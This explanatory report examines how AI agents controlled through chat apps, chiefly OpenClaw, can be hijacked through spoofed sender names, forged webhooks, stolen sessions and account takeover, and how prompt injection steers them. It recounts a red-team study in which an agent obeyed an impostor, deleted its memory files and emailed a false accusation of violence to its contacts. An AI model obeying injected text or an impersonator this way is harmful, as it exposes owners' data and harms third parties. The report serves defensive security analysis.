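# Account Hijack and Prompt Injection Risks in AI Assistants Controlled by Chat Messages

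## How a chat message becomes an action on a computer

A messaging-controlled assistant is an AI agent that receives instructions through a chat app and carries them out on a computer. An agent here is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model outputs a request for an action, the program performs it and returns the result, and the model then outputs the next request. The program acts through tools such as a shell (the program that runs typed commands), a file system and a web browser. The owner is the person the assistant serves and whose files and accounts it can use. For example, an owner on a train can text the assistant to look something up on a computer at home.

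All this depends on the assumption that an account's owner wants whatever a message from that account asks for. This is usually true, but not when someone else is sending the messages. The assumption also gives no protection when the assistant follows text from a web page or an attachment that nobody sent as an order.

### OpenClaw and its nearest rival

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, published OpenClaw, the best documented of these assistants, in November 2025. In his announcement of the OpenClaw name, he recalled that it began as a weekend project with the working title "WhatsApp Relay". He first released it as Clawdbot, a pun on Anthropic's model Claude, but Anthropic's lawyers asked him to reconsider the name, and in January 2026 it became Moltbot. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) dates the final name to January 29.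 By mid-February, according to O'Reilly, Steinberger had joined OpenAI and the project had moved to an open-source foundation.

TechSpot described version 2026.8.1, which the project calls OpenClaw 2.0, as the largest update since the launch. It simplified installation, rebuilt the browser app and let several people work with one assistant in a shared session. The developers wrote in their announcement that it contained roughly half of all the code changes the project had ever accepted. Much of the published security research dates from the spring and therefore describes the older code. Development has continued since, and OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* added full backups, among other changes.

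It is hard to say how many people run OpenClaw. GitHub, which hosts its code, lets users star a project, which is roughly like bookmarking it. The latest count, about 389,000 stars in September 2026, comes from ClawBeat's *Hermes Went From 6K to 243K Github Stars* (2026). This is a machine-written summary on a news site, so the exact number may be wrong, but the scale is not in doubt. *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (Cochran, 2026), a post on GitHub's own blog, calls OpenClaw the fastest-growing project in the site's history. Downloads vary much more. MindStudio, a software vendor, reports a low of about 835,000 a week in May and a peak of 4.7 million shortly afterwards. Neither stars nor downloads show how many people use the program, because one person can download it many times and many people star projects they never install.

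OpenClaw's nearest rival is Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research. ClawBeat reported that it had 243,000 stars in September, up from about 6,000 six months earlier. Like OpenClaw, Hermes Agent lets users give it orders through Telegram and other messaging apps, and it keeps a memory between conversations.

### From phone to computer and back

Suppose the owner texts the assistant: "find the invoice and send it to me."

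The phone sends the message to a channel, the messaging service through which the assistant receives orders and sends replies. The service checks that the message comes from a device with a valid login to the account, but it cannot determine who is holding the phone. It then delivers the text with a channel identity, which is the information it provides to the assistant about the sender, such as a numeric ID, phone number, or display name.

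On the owner's side, the message arrives at the gateway, the program that receives channel messages, checks the sender and passes permitted messages to the agent. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* describes a single gateway that holds all the messaging connections. Within the gateway, a separate piece of code called a channel adapter handles each service. Suwansathit and colleagues found that the adapter compares the channel identity with a sender allowlist, the list of accounts that may give orders. This check has failed where adapters relied on details a sender can change. On most channels, according to OpenClaw's *Security*, an unknown sender receives a short pairing code, and the gateway doesn't process the message unless someone approves the sender.

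The gateway checks software that connects to it directly more strictly than it checks people who send it messages. A program such as the desktop app must sign a cryptographic challenge and normally present a token or password, and a new device connecting from elsewhere needs explicit approval. The owner's text message includes no such credentials, so the gateway relies on the messaging service to identify the sender, and the later steps use that identification without checking it again.

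OpenClaw's *Messages* describes how the gateway handles the message next. The gateway first assigns it to a session, a conversation with its own history. By default, all direct chats share the same main session. The gateway then discards duplicates, since services sometimes deliver a message twice after a dropped connection. If the agent is already working on a task, the gateway injects the new message into it. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* states that the label used to pick the session only routes messages and grants no rights, though people reporting security flaws have mistaken it for a credential.

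The program then builds the prompt, the text that the model will read. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* lists the parts of the standing instructions: a base prompt, the text of any installed skills (instruction files for specific tasks) and some background files. The conversation so far and the owner's request come next. The program sends all of this to the model, which may run on a company's servers or on the owner's machine.

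The model outputs a tool call, a structured request to run a tool with specific inputs. Here the call might be a search of the Downloads folder for file names containing "invoice". Before running the tool, the program checks the inputs against the tool's schema, a description of the fields the tool accepts and their types. This check catches malformed requests, but it would not block a well-formed search for "passwords".

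If the tool call is a shell command, a command policy applies. Suwansathit and colleagues describe three phases in OpenClaw: the program compares the command's text with an allowlist, checks for an approval (a person's consent to that specific action), and then executes the command. How much the policy blocks depends on its settings. By default, OpenClaw with a single owner runs commands on the host computer without asking. Commands run either directly on the machine or in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks they can reach.

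Suppose the search finds three files. The model receives their names and opens the most recent file to check that it is the right invoice. This step matters because it adds the contents of a document written by a supplier to the prompt. After confirming that it is the right invoice, the model calls the messaging tool with the file attached, the gateway passes it to the channel, and the invoice appears on the owner's phone. The run ends once the gateway has confirmation of the final reply.

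The last step could have gone differently and still passed every check. By default, an OpenClaw agent with the messaging tool can send messages to other conversations, even through other messaging services. The developers advertise this ability in their announcement of OpenClaw 2.0, in which an owner's brother asks by iMessage which iPad the owner bought for their father. The assistant finds the receipt in the owner's email and answers the brother itself. This is useful, and it makes sending information from a private mailbox to another person's phone an ordinary feature of the product. None of the checks along the way establishes whether the owner wanted a given message sent, and even the sender check, which comes closest, only identifies an account.

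### Why the model receives orders and data as one text

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and produces the tokens that should come next. Anything it needs to take into account must be in that sequence. Once the assistant has opened the invoice, the sequence contains the developers' instructions, the earlier conversation, the owner's request, a list of file names and the text of the invoice, one after another.

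Ordinary software can keep commands separate from data. A well-written database program sends a command and a customer's name by different routes, so a name that reads like a command does no harm. A language model receives the owner's instructions and the contents of documents through the same input. If a line in an invoice reads like an instruction, the model has to infer from wording and context that the line is part of the document and did not come from the owner.

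Developers try to help the model by labeling untrusted text. OpenClaw's program inserts forwarded messages and chat history as blocks marked untrusted. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* explains that the program also puts boundary markers around the text of attached documents to identify the source as external. In addition, the program deletes certain special strings that some models would read as the start of a new speaker's turn. Deleting these strings is a real barrier, but only against that one trick. Unlike file permissions, which apply regardless of the model's output, the markers are more text in the same sequence and work only to the extent that the model has learned to follow them.

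For this reason, Suwansathit and colleagues add a stage they call "context manipulation" to the usual list of steps in a computer attack. An attacker who controls what the model reads does not need to break into anything or run any code, because the model issues the harmful tool call itself. The program that executes the call cannot distinguish it from one the owner wanted.

The number of security advisories (notices of a flaw) filed against OpenClaw is poor evidence of how often injected text steers its model. Researchers filed 470 advisories between January 31 and April 15, 2026. Only 11 concerned the text the model reads, while 240 concerned the gateway's connections and the handling of incoming channel messages. But advisories record defects in code. In their threat model, OpenClaw's developers tell readers to "assume the model can be manipulated", and they close a report without action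 if it shows only that injected text can steer the model, with no bypass of a policy, a login or a sandbox.

### What full computer access covers

Scientific American's *OpenClaw* quotes early users who called the program "AI with hands" and notes that many of them install it on a Mac mini that they leave on day and night. The program's access depends on the setup. When people say an assistant has full access to a computer, they generally mean it can do everything their own user account can do. That may not include administrator rights, but it covers most of what a person would mind losing.

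The shell comes first because it gives access to so much of the rest. The assistant can use it to run any program the user can run, install new ones and connect to other machines. An agent outside a sandbox can also read and change any file the user can, including documents unrelated to the task. In OpenClaw, the owner has to turn the sandbox on.

Browser sessions are easier to overlook. After a login, a website stores a small file called a cookie so that it can recognize the visitor without asking for the password again. If the assistant's browser is already logged in to webmail or a shop, the assistant can act there without knowing the password. Stored tokens are a greater risk. These are long strings that programs present in place of a password, and they are often kept in plain files on the disk. Someone who copies a token can often use it from a different computer until it expires or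 somebody revokes it, so the damage can continue after the assistant is no longer involved. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) lists such keys, along with chat histories and financial documents, among the things that a flaw in an add-on skill could expose.

Sending messages also matters, though it seems less dangerous than running shell commands, because the assistant writes from accounts that the owner's friends and colleagues may recognise. An owner can also connect phones and other computers to an OpenClaw gateway as "nodes", which can give the assistant access to their cameras, screens and locations.

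All this makes up the assistant's delegated authority, the set of actions it can take on the owner's behalf. OpenClaw's developers say that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares that authority. They consider this fine among people who already trust each other, and tell anyone else to run separate gateways.

### The terms, and three kinds of attacker

Authentication means establishing who is making a request, as a messaging service does when the owner logs in on a new phone. Authorization means deciding what a party may do once its identity is established, as the gateway does when it finds the owner's number on the sender allowlist and lets the order through. In an account takeover, an attacker gains the ability to send messages from the owner's real account, for example by picking up the owner's unlocked phone and texting the assistant. The service identifies the account correctly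 and the gateway applies its rule correctly, so the attacker's orders are accepted as the owner's.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker messages the assistant, for instance when a group chat member words a message so that the model drops a rule the owner gave it. It is indirect when the text is in content that the assistant reads while doing a task. Wang and colleagues describe a user asking an agent to summarise a web page that contains hidden instructions to disclose what else is in the agent's context. Restricting who can message the assistant does not prevent indirect injection, because the owner may be the only person who messaged it.

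Exfiltration means moving private data to a place the attacker can read. For example, the assistant could email a folder of tax records to the attacker, using only the tools it used to deliver the invoice.

Account takeover and prompt injection both end with the assistant working for someone else, but only injection requires the model to make a mistake. In an injection, the model treats an outsider's text as an instruction it should obey, and a better model will do this less often. A thief with the owner's account can simply ask for the tax records, and there may be nothing odd about the request, since the model is meant to obey the owner. OpenClaw's developers write that most failures amount to "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked". They have strangers and untrusted acquaintances in mind, but the description fits the thief even better, because the thief gets past the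 sender check that stops most strangers.

| Attacker | Way in | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger who can message the assistant | The channel, under the stranger's own identity | The sender allowlist or pairing; if the gateway admits the stranger, the model's resistance, the command policy and any sandbox |
| Someone who holds the owner's account | The channel, under the owner's identity | The sender check passes; the command policy and any sandbox remain, as do approvals if they travel by a route the attacker does not control |
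| Someone who can only place content where the assistant will read it | A web page, email or file that the assistant opens during a task | No sender check applies to the content; the model's ability to tell data from orders comes first, then the command policy, approvals and any sandbox |

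## What the assistant knows about who is writing

An order reaches the gateway as text with a few fields of data about its sender. The person who wrote it is several steps away from those fields. That person has a phone with a device session, which is a login to a messaging account that lasts until somebody ends it. The same account may have other sessions on a laptop or an old tablet. The account has a sender ID, usually a number that the service assigns at sign-up and never changes. It also has a display name, which the account holder can change at any time. On some services it also has a username, which only one account can hold at once but which its holder can give up.

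A person, an account, a display name and a device session usually go together, but two people can share a phone, and a stranger can copy a display name in seconds. The gateway has no data on most of this. The sample sender allowlist in OpenClaw's *Pairing* contains numeric IDs for Discord and Telegram and a phone number for WhatsApp. An owner can enter accounts there, but not people or device sessions, so the check treats an order from the owner's phone the same as one from a lost tablet that is still logged in to the owner's account.

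The assumption that a message from the owner's account says what the owner wants is therefore the conclusion of an argument with four premises:

1. The message really came through the messaging service.
2. The gateway checks an identifier that nobody else can adopt.
3. Only the owner controls the account with that identifier.
4. The text the model acts on expresses the owner's will.

If one of these premises is false, the conclusion can be true only by luck. Premises 1 and 2 are claims about software, and developers can make them true by writing the gateway correctly. No sender check can establish premise 3 or 4, because premise 3 depends on what happens to the account elsewhere, such as whether someone has stolen a login, and premise 4 depends on the other text the model reads along with the order.

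In their security guidance, OpenClaw's developers advise owners to decide first who may talk to the assistant, then where it may act, and to rely on the model last. This is sensible because text can easily steer a model, but it makes a mistake in the sender check more serious.

### Deciding who may write

OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* describes four policies for direct messages. Under "disabled", the gateway ignores direct messages. Under "allowlist", it accepts only listed senders. Under "open", it accepts anyone, but the owner must confirm this choice by adding a wildcard to the sender allowlist. Under "pairing", the default, it holds back unknown senders until someone approves them.

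A pairing code has eight characters and expires after an hour. The gateway sends one only when it creates a new request, so a stranger who keeps writing gets roughly one code an hour. Each of the assistant's accounts on a channel can have at most three pending requests, and the gateway ignores further ones until one expires or the owner deals with it. This limit protects the owner from a flood of requests, but three strangers can use it to keep a genuine new contact waiting, which is more of a nuisance than a danger.

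An owner setting up a new assistant texts it from a phone, reads the code there and types it on the computer, which is good evidence that one person has both devices. When somebody else asks for access, the code shows only that the approval matches the request, and the owner still has to find out who the requester is. The owner can also approve a request without typing a code, from a queue in OpenClaw's browser app that shows the sender ID and some other details. Few people know their friends' numeric IDs, but an owner who relies on a familiar name instead is making the same mistake that OpenClaw's developers had repeatedly made in their code.

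If an owner approves a sender from the command line and OpenClaw has no "command owner" yet, it gives that sender the role. A command owner can update the program, restart the gateway, change its configuration and approve commands. Someone who tests pairing with a friend's account before their own therefore gives the friend these powers. The browser app makes the role a separate checkbox, which is safer. Once a command owner exists, OpenClaw limits later approvals to direct messages, and no pairing approval lets a sender give orders in a group.

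Pairing is arguably the wrong default for an assistant with a single owner. Nobody else needs access, so pairing only creates a chance to approve the wrong person. OpenClaw's Telegram instructions recommend an allowlist of numeric IDs for such bots. They also warn that under an open policy, any Telegram account that finds or guesses the bot's username can command it.

### How often the check has failed

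Suwansathit and colleagues at Texas A&M University sorted 470 advisories and found that 119 concerned channel input, the code that receives messages and checks their senders. Only the gateway's own connections had more, with 121.

The paper's detailed breakdown covers a smaller group, the 35 advisories in the February snapshot that concerned channel input. In 13, the sender allowlist accepted names that users could change. Another 10 involved failures to verify that a message came from the service. The remaining 12 concerned adapters that leaked credentials or passed unfiltered outside text to the model. For example, one adapter wrote Telegram bot tokens, the passwords to bot accounts, into its debugging log.

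Suwansathit and colleagues also attribute all 119 advisories to "a single recurring root cause", the use of changeable sender fields. Their breakdown does not support this, because such fields account for 13 of the first 35 advisories, a little over a third, and the paper does not sort the 84 later ones in the same way. It is safer to say that changeable names were the most common cause among the 35 advisories the team read closely.

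*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) reports that access control failures were among the most common weaknesses described in 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about OpenClaw's security. That category is much wider than sender checks, so the finding only loosely suggests that sender checks are a problem. The study also did not confirm that attackers could exploit each reported weakness.

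### Messages that skip the service

A gateway can connect to the service and ask for new messages, in which case it knows where they came from. Alternatively, the service can send each message to a web address on the gateway, called a webhook, but anyone who finds that address can also send something to it.

Services deal with this by signing the messages they send. The service and the gateway share a secret. The service uses HMAC-SHA256 to compute a short code from the message and the secret, then attaches the code to the message. The gateway repeats the computation and compares the two codes. They won't match if someone without the secret wrote or changed the message.

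The 10 webhook advisories describe adapters that accepted requests without this check. The adapter for Telnyx, a telephone and text-message service for businesses, did not verify signatures at all. The one for Telegram skipped verification when it should not have. The adapter for Twilio, a service similar to Telnyx, made an exception for requests that appeared to come from the same computer. Many people run a gateway behind a proxy, a program that receives outside traffic and passes it on, which can make requests from anywhere appear to come from the same computer and so qualify for the exception. The Twilio exception was an option that the documentation described as "less secure".

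Without premise 1, premise 2 gives no protection, because even a correct sender allowlist is useless against a forged request. The attacker writes the sender field and can enter the owner's numeric ID. Sender IDs are not secret, and services do not design them to be.

The count of 10 may be slightly too high. The paper lists Discord among the affected channels, but OpenClaw's developers say they often close reports about Discord webhook signatures because the code path they describe does not exist. It is unclear whether any of the 10 is such a report. Either way, the Telnyx and Twilio cases show that premise 1 was false for some channels. The fix was to require a valid signature every time.

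### Names where there should have been numbers

Nextcloud Talk, the chat service in the Nextcloud office software, gives every user a permanent ID and a display name that the user can edit. OpenClaw's adapter checked a sender's ID against the allowlist and, if that failed, checked the display name. If the owner had listed the user whose permanent ID is "alice", any other user on the same system could change their display name to "alice" and give the assistant orders, without special rights or technical skill.

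The developers included name matching deliberately. The function that made the comparison had a separate result for "matched by name", and the automated tests confirmed that name matching worked. Suwansathit and colleagues read this as a convenience feature whose developers never considered that somebody might take another person's name on purpose.

The Telegram flaw required more patience from an attacker, though a stranger could also gain access by chance. Telegram gives each account a permanent number and lets the holder register a unique username, which somebody else can claim if the holder releases it. If an owner listed "@alice" to admit a friend and the friend later dropped that username, the assistant would admit whoever claimed it next, and the owner would have no reason to recheck the list. OSV's *GHSA-mj5r-hh7j-4gxf* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, records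 the fix in version 2026.2.14, which accepts only numeric IDs for Telegram senders.

Both fixes mainly removed code. The adapters already compared permanent IDs correctly, but they also accepted a matching name, so the developers removed the name comparison. A check for suspicious names would not have helped, because a copied name is identical to the original. In the Nextcloud Talk adapter, the developers also removed the name from the function's inputs and "matched by name" from its possible results, so any other code that still relied on name matching would cause an error when a developer built the program. For Telegram, they reversed an old test that had confirmed that usernames worked, so it now confirms that the gateway blocks them.

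Removing the feature meant that owners with usernames in their sender allowlists needed numeric IDs instead, so the developers added a repair command that looks up each username on Telegram and replaces it with the holder's ID. But the command finds whoever holds the username when it runs. If someone else has already taken "@alice", the command adds the new holder's permanent ID to the allowlist, and that person keeps access even after giving up the username.

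### The same flaw in other channels

Suwansathit and colleagues argued in April that the flaw recurred because different developers wrote the adapters and each adapter did its own checking. They wrote that a single shared function would have prevented all 13 cases. In June, the same problem was publicly disclosed in more channels.

OSV's *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86* (2026) reports that a Slack user who could change their display name could match an allowlist entry meant for somebody else. OSV has nearly identical advisories for Discord (*CVE-2026-53849*, 2026), Matrix (*CVE-2026-53811*, 2026) and the Vietnamese messaging app Zalo (*GHSA-w7m7-3xcf-mp48*). VPNCentral's *Five OpenClaw Flaws Let Attackers Hijack Trusted AI Agent Access* and IANS Research's *OpenClaw Zero-Days Allow Attackers to Hijack Agents Across Messaging Platforms* (2026) both include a fifth channel, Microsoft Teams.

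| Channel | What the check accepted | First fixed version | Severity out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram | Username | 2026.2.14 | 6.9 |
| Slack | Display name | 2026.5.3 | 8.6 |
| Zalo | Display name | 2026.5.3 | 8.6 |
| Discord | Display name | 2026.5.7 | 8.6 |
| Matrix | Display name | 2026.5.7 | 7.7 |

The later flaws involve much the same basic mistake as Telegram's, but they have higher scores, mainly because the assessors rated the possible damage as high, whereas they had rated it low for Telegram.

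OSV's *GHSA-rmxw-jxxx-4cpc* (February 2026) describes an earlier bypass in the Matrix channel. A full Matrix ID consists of a name and a server, like an email address. The adapter could accept a display name, or the name without its server, and anyone can register the same name on a different server.

According to VPNCentral, the later flaws were less obvious than the Nextcloud Talk one. An adapter might compare permanent IDs while it was running, but at startup it looked up any names on the allowlist and converted them to IDs. An attacker who had taken a display name on the allowlist before a restart could get their own permanent ID added, and the gateway would then let them in.

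In such a case, premise 2 is true but the sender is still the wrong person, so the premise must also require that the identifier in the list belong to the person the owner meant to admit. A permanent ID prevents later confusion, but it cannot correct a mistake made when the entry was added. Both the Telegram repair command and an approval based on a familiar name can introduce such a mistake.

The researchers found the five flaws with a tool called agentgg, which turns old advisories into search patterns for similar code. Only one pattern produced matches, and it matched in all five channels. That suggests the developers could have found the remaining cases soon after the Telegram fix if they had looked for them.

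OpenClaw now matches on IDs by default, but its documentation still lists a setting that turns name matching back on for Discord, Slack, Google Chat, Microsoft Teams and four other channels. The setting's name begins with "dangerously", and the program's security audit warns about it. An owner might still want it because people know each other by name. Phone numbers are a compromise between names and IDs. They are harder for an impostor to take than a display name, but phone companies reassign abandoned numbers, so an owner who changes number should also remove the old one from the list.

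### When the model has to recognize the owner

If the gateway admits several people, the model has to identify which of them is the owner. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works with six OpenClaw agents on isolated virtual machines with Discord, email and unrestricted shell access. Both owners and outsiders could message the agents. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break the agents.

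A researcher had asked an agent called Ash for private information, and Ash had refused. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris", the name of Ash's owner. This failed in the same channel because the researcher's Discord user ID had not changed and Ash noticed the mismatch. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the false name. Ash had no record of the earlier conversation there and accepted the researcher as Chris based on the name and tone. When the researcher told it to, Ash deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and character. The researcher could also rename Ash and reassign administrative access.

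In a second test, a researcher used the same trick to spread a false accusation. Posing as Chris, the researcher told Ash that an invented person, "Haman Harasha", was planning violence, and asked it to warn everyone it could. Ash emailed its whole contact list, and within minutes other participants were asking about the message. Ash also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but its account there was suspended.

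The Discord ID was presumably available in the private channel too, but the agent had nothing to compare it with. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions, which they call a partial remedy. The model would still have to make the comparison. A gateway with a working sender allowlist containing only Chris's numeric ID would have blocked the private message before the model read it, but this works only for owners who do not need the assistant to talk to other people.

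These cases show that the failure is possible, but the study does not estimate how common it is. Several researchers tried to pose as the owner and failed before one succeeded. Both successes involved Ash, which ran on the open-weights model Kimi K2.5, and an early version of OpenClaw. Other models may do better or worse.

In another test, two agents, Doug and Mira, reached the right conclusion but relied on an unreliable check. A researcher wrote to them from his own email address, claiming to be their owner, Andy, and saying that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord and email accounts. Both agents refused to believe him. They asked for confirmation on Discord and got a reply from Andy's account saying it was still him. This was true, but an impostor would have given the same answer. The researcher then offered a photograph and answers to personal questions, which the agents rejected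 because he controlled them. This caution is reasonable against a stranger, but it would also have shut out a real owner who had lost the account, which is the situation in which premise 3 fails.

### A shared tablet, a group and a quotation

Suppose a couple share a tablet that is logged in to one partner's WhatsApp account, and the other partner uses it to tell the assistant to cancel a hotel booking. The message came through WhatsApp and the number is correct, so premises 1 and 2 are true, but the order did not come from the account owner. The sender allowlist cannot distinguish the partners because both write from the same number. The owner may have accepted this for a hotel booking by sharing the tablet, but is unlikely to have meant to share everything the assistant can reach.

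The couple could use separate accounts and let both write to the assistant. The gateway could then tell them apart, but in the default shared session each might learn what the other had asked. OpenClaw therefore recommends giving each sender a separate session. This protects privacy, but the Ash case shows that a new session also loses any earlier grounds for suspicion. Separate sessions are still the better choice for two people, as long as the gateway identifies senders by checking IDs and doesn't rely on the model to recognize them.

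In a group chat, the gateway has to check both the group and the sender. An owner can let only listed members give orders or let everyone in the group do so. OpenClaw's documentation is inconsistent about letting everyone give orders. One page calls this open policy a last resort unless the owner fully trusts everyone in the room, while newer-style guidance describes it as normal for a private group of family, friends or colleagues. Even in a trusted group, the owner may not control who joins, and any member who can add people can in effect authorize new senders.

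Many owners also set the assistant to respond in groups only when somebody mentions it. A mention does not identify the sender, since anyone in the group can type the assistant's name. OpenClaw therefore checks the group and sender rules before looking for a mention. Replying to one of the assistant's messages counts as a mention, but the allowlist still blocks unlisted senders.

Quoted messages are harder to handle. Suppose an unlisted member of a group writes a long message, and the owner replies to it with "please deal with this". The gateway lets the order through because the owner sent it. By default, it also passes the quoted message to the model. An owner can restrict this to text from listed senders, with or without an exception for explicitly quoted messages. OpenClaw's developers treat reports that the model can see text from unlisted senders as suggestions for stricter settings,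 not as failures of the sender check. This is correct by their definition, because the unlisted member did not trigger anything. But if the quoted message asks for a file to be sent to a particular address, it is unclear how much of that the owner has agreed to, and the sender ID does not help determine this.

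## How attackers take over the account or its credentials

Messaging services make it easy to add a device to an account or move the account to a new phone, because people often do both. Attackers use the same features to take over accounts. If they succeed, premise 3 is false, because the owner is no longer the only person who controls the account. Other attackers steal credentials from the computer that runs the assistant, which can give them even more access.

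### Linking the attacker's device

WhatsApp and Signal let people link extra devices, such as a laptop, to the account on their phone. The account holder approves each link by scanning a QR code with the phone or, on WhatsApp, by entering a short code. In deceptive device linking, an attacker starts this process on their own device and tricks the account holder into approving it.

Gen's *GhostPairing Attacks* describes a WhatsApp hijacking campaign that the company, which owns Norton and Avast, first noticed in Czechia. *WhatsApp Scam Hijacks Accounts via Linked Devices Feature* (Mascellino, 2026) dates the research to December 2025. Victims received a message from a contact about a photo, with a link to a fake Facebook page. The page got WhatsApp to issue a linking code for the victim's number and presented the code as a security check. Victims who entered it in WhatsApp gave the attacker's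 browser access to their account. The attackers rarely used QR codes because most victims opened the page on the phone they would have needed to scan the code.

The attacker could then read synced conversations, receive new messages and write to anyone as the victim, while the victim's phone kept working. WhatsApp shows a prompt before linking the device, but the victim has just read on the fake page to expect one. After that, the main trace is an entry in the account's list of linked devices, and the attacker keeps access until someone removes the device. Gen gives no number of victims.

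Malwarebytes' *WhatsApp account takeover scam asks you to "vote for my friend"* (2026) reported a similar scam on August 3. A contact asks the victim to vote in an online contest, and the voting link starts the same linking process. The process involves no password login, so the victim gets no password reset email or failed login alert. Malwarebytes found the scam in submissions to its scam-checking tool and also gives no victim count.

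The voting request was at least six months old when Mascellino presented it as a new lure. Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory Involving The Compromise Of Whatsapp Accounts* (2026) warned about a fake dance competition in February, though the police knew of no losses at the time. *Week 21* (2026), a May bulletin from Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), described an increase in reports about a contest for a girl called Sofia.

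According to the Singapore Police Force, victims found out that their accounts had been hijacked only when their contacts told them about strange requests. An attacker who wants to use the assistant has no reason to message the contacts, so the owner wouldn't get this warning. Messages sent from a linked device normally also appear on the owner's phone, so the owner might see a command they didn't write if they open the chat before the attacker deletes the message.

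The gateway has even less information for telling the attacker from the owner. OpenClaw's *WhatsApp* says the sender allowlist for direct messages contains phone numbers, and a linked device writes from the owner's number. The attacker may also learn what the assistant can do by reading recent messages before giving it any orders. MITRE's *Linked Devices* (2025), an entry in a non-profit's catalog of attack techniques, notes that WhatsApp automatically sends a copy of these messages to a newly linked device. On Signal, the user has to choose to transfer them.

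Attackers can sometimes take over an account without deceiving its owner. MITRE records that Sandworm, a Russian hacking group, linked Signal accounts on phones captured on the battlefield to its own systems.

Some WhatsApp accounts now require a passkey, a cryptographic login kept on the account holder's devices, to link another device. Nous Research's *WhatsApp Setup*, the instructions for Hermes Agent, explains how to handle this requirement but not which accounts have it. The requirement should make it harder to trick people into linking an attacker's device, because approving a code would no longer be enough.

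### Moving the account to another phone

When someone sets up WhatsApp on a new phone, the service texts a six-digit verification code to their number. An attacker phishing for this code enters the owner's number on their own phone and tricks the owner into revealing the code. The account then moves to the attacker's phone, and the owner's phone logs out.

The NCSC bulletin first says that victims of the voting scam lose access whether they reveal a code or scan a QR code. But its recovery advice assumes that people who scanned a QR code may still have access, which matches Gen's findings. Victims who revealed a code have to register their number again, which logs the attacker out. If the attacker has set a PIN, the victim may have to wait seven days to get back in.

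*Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts*, a March 2026 notice from the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, gives the only figure for the number of victims. It reports that Russian intelligence services had gained access to thousands of accounts worldwide, mainly by posing as Signal's support staff. Victims who approved a linked device kept access to their accounts, while those who gave away a code and a PIN lost it. The notice doesn't give the number in each group. The targets were officials, military personnel, politicians and journalists, so the figure is weak evidence of the risk to an ordinary account owner.

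Three months later, FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications* (2026) reported that the attackers had also begun asking for backup recovery keys, which let them read old messages and take over the account. The key stays valid even if the victim opens a new account with the same number, so the attacker may be able to take over that account too. An owner who gets their number back and lets it command the assistant again therefore remains at risk until they generate a new key. The second notice gives no new victim count. Mendes's *US offers $10 million to identify hackers targeting Signal and WhatsApp users* (2026) reported the reward a few days later.

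In a SIM swap, the attacker gets the code without the owner's help by persuading or bribing someone at the phone company to move the owner's number to a different SIM card. The owner's text messages then go to the attacker. In January 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission confirmed that a SIM swap was behind the takeover of its account on X. The owner's phone loses mobile service, which is a clear warning, but an owner on Wi-Fi may not notice for a while. To recover the account, the owner first has to get the number back from the phone company. An account PIN helps more against SIM swapping than against phishing, because the attacker has had no chance to ask the owner for it.

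On Telegram, by contrast, logging in on a new phone adds a session and leaves the existing ones running, and Telegram notifies them of the new login. An owner whose login code has been phished therefore usually keeps access and has a chance to end the attacker's session.

On WhatsApp and Signal, moving an account to a new phone also changes its encryption keys, and the apps can notify contacts that the security code has changed. A gateway could then hold back orders until the owner confirms the change through a channel the attacker doesn't control. OpenClaw's rules for admitting WhatsApp messages don't include this step.

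### Why encryption does not help

End-to-end encryption lets only the devices in a conversation read its messages. It keeps out the messaging company and anyone listening on the network, but it doesn't verify who is using the devices. Each linked device has its own keys, so when the assistant replies, its software encrypts a copy for every device on the owner's account, including the attacker's. Commands from the attacker's device are also properly encrypted, so the gateway decrypts them like any others. In both notices, the FBI and CISA say the attackers compromised individual accounts and did not break the apps' encryption.

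The gateway is also one of these devices. The assistant's computer stores the conversation in readable form, so the encryption no longer protects it there.

### Copying a session

An infostealer is malware that searches a computer for passwords, cookies and other valuable files and sends them to its operator. If the owner uses a messaging app on a laptop, the app's session files identify the laptop to the service as an approved device. A thief who copies these files may be able to send messages as the owner without entering a login code or linking a new device. Hudson Rock (2026), a company that tracks infostealers, says this malware already has modules for reading Telegram's data.

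When an attacker copies a session, the owner keeps access and may get no warning. The copied session may appear only as the laptop it came from, so the usual advice to look for unfamiliar devices may not reveal it. The owner would have to log out that laptop to remove the attacker.

The assistant's computer also stores session files. OpenClaw and Hermes Agent both connect to WhatsApp as linked devices, and Nous Research warns that the session folder "grants full access to the WhatsApp account". Hermes Agent restricts the folder to the user account it runs under. This keeps out other users of the computer, but malware usually runs under the same account. In a test, the security company Straiker copied WhatsApp credentials from an assistant's computer. It mentions only metadata surveillance as the result, which is much less than full access.

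### What a bot token permits

On Telegram, an assistant usually has its own bot account. Whoever has the bot token can read new messages to the bot and write as the bot to people who have already started a chat with it. They can't write as the owner, because Telegram attaches the sender's ID to each message. A working sender allowlist therefore stops a thief who has only the token from giving the assistant commands.

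A thief who has the bot's Telegram token can also pose as the assistant and, for example, ask the owner for a password. They can also collect the owner's orders before the gateway does, which would make the assistant seem to ignore its owner. The owner can end this by having Telegram issue a new token. Discord bots have similar tokens. Slack issues both bot tokens and user tokens. A user token lets its holder act for the person who authorized it, so a Slack user needs to know which kind the gateway has.

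If the channel uses a webhook, the gateway's configuration file can contain the signing secret as well as the token. A thief who copies the whole file could then forge a message with the owner's ID and a valid signature. In that case premise 1 is false, even though nobody has accessed the owner's account.

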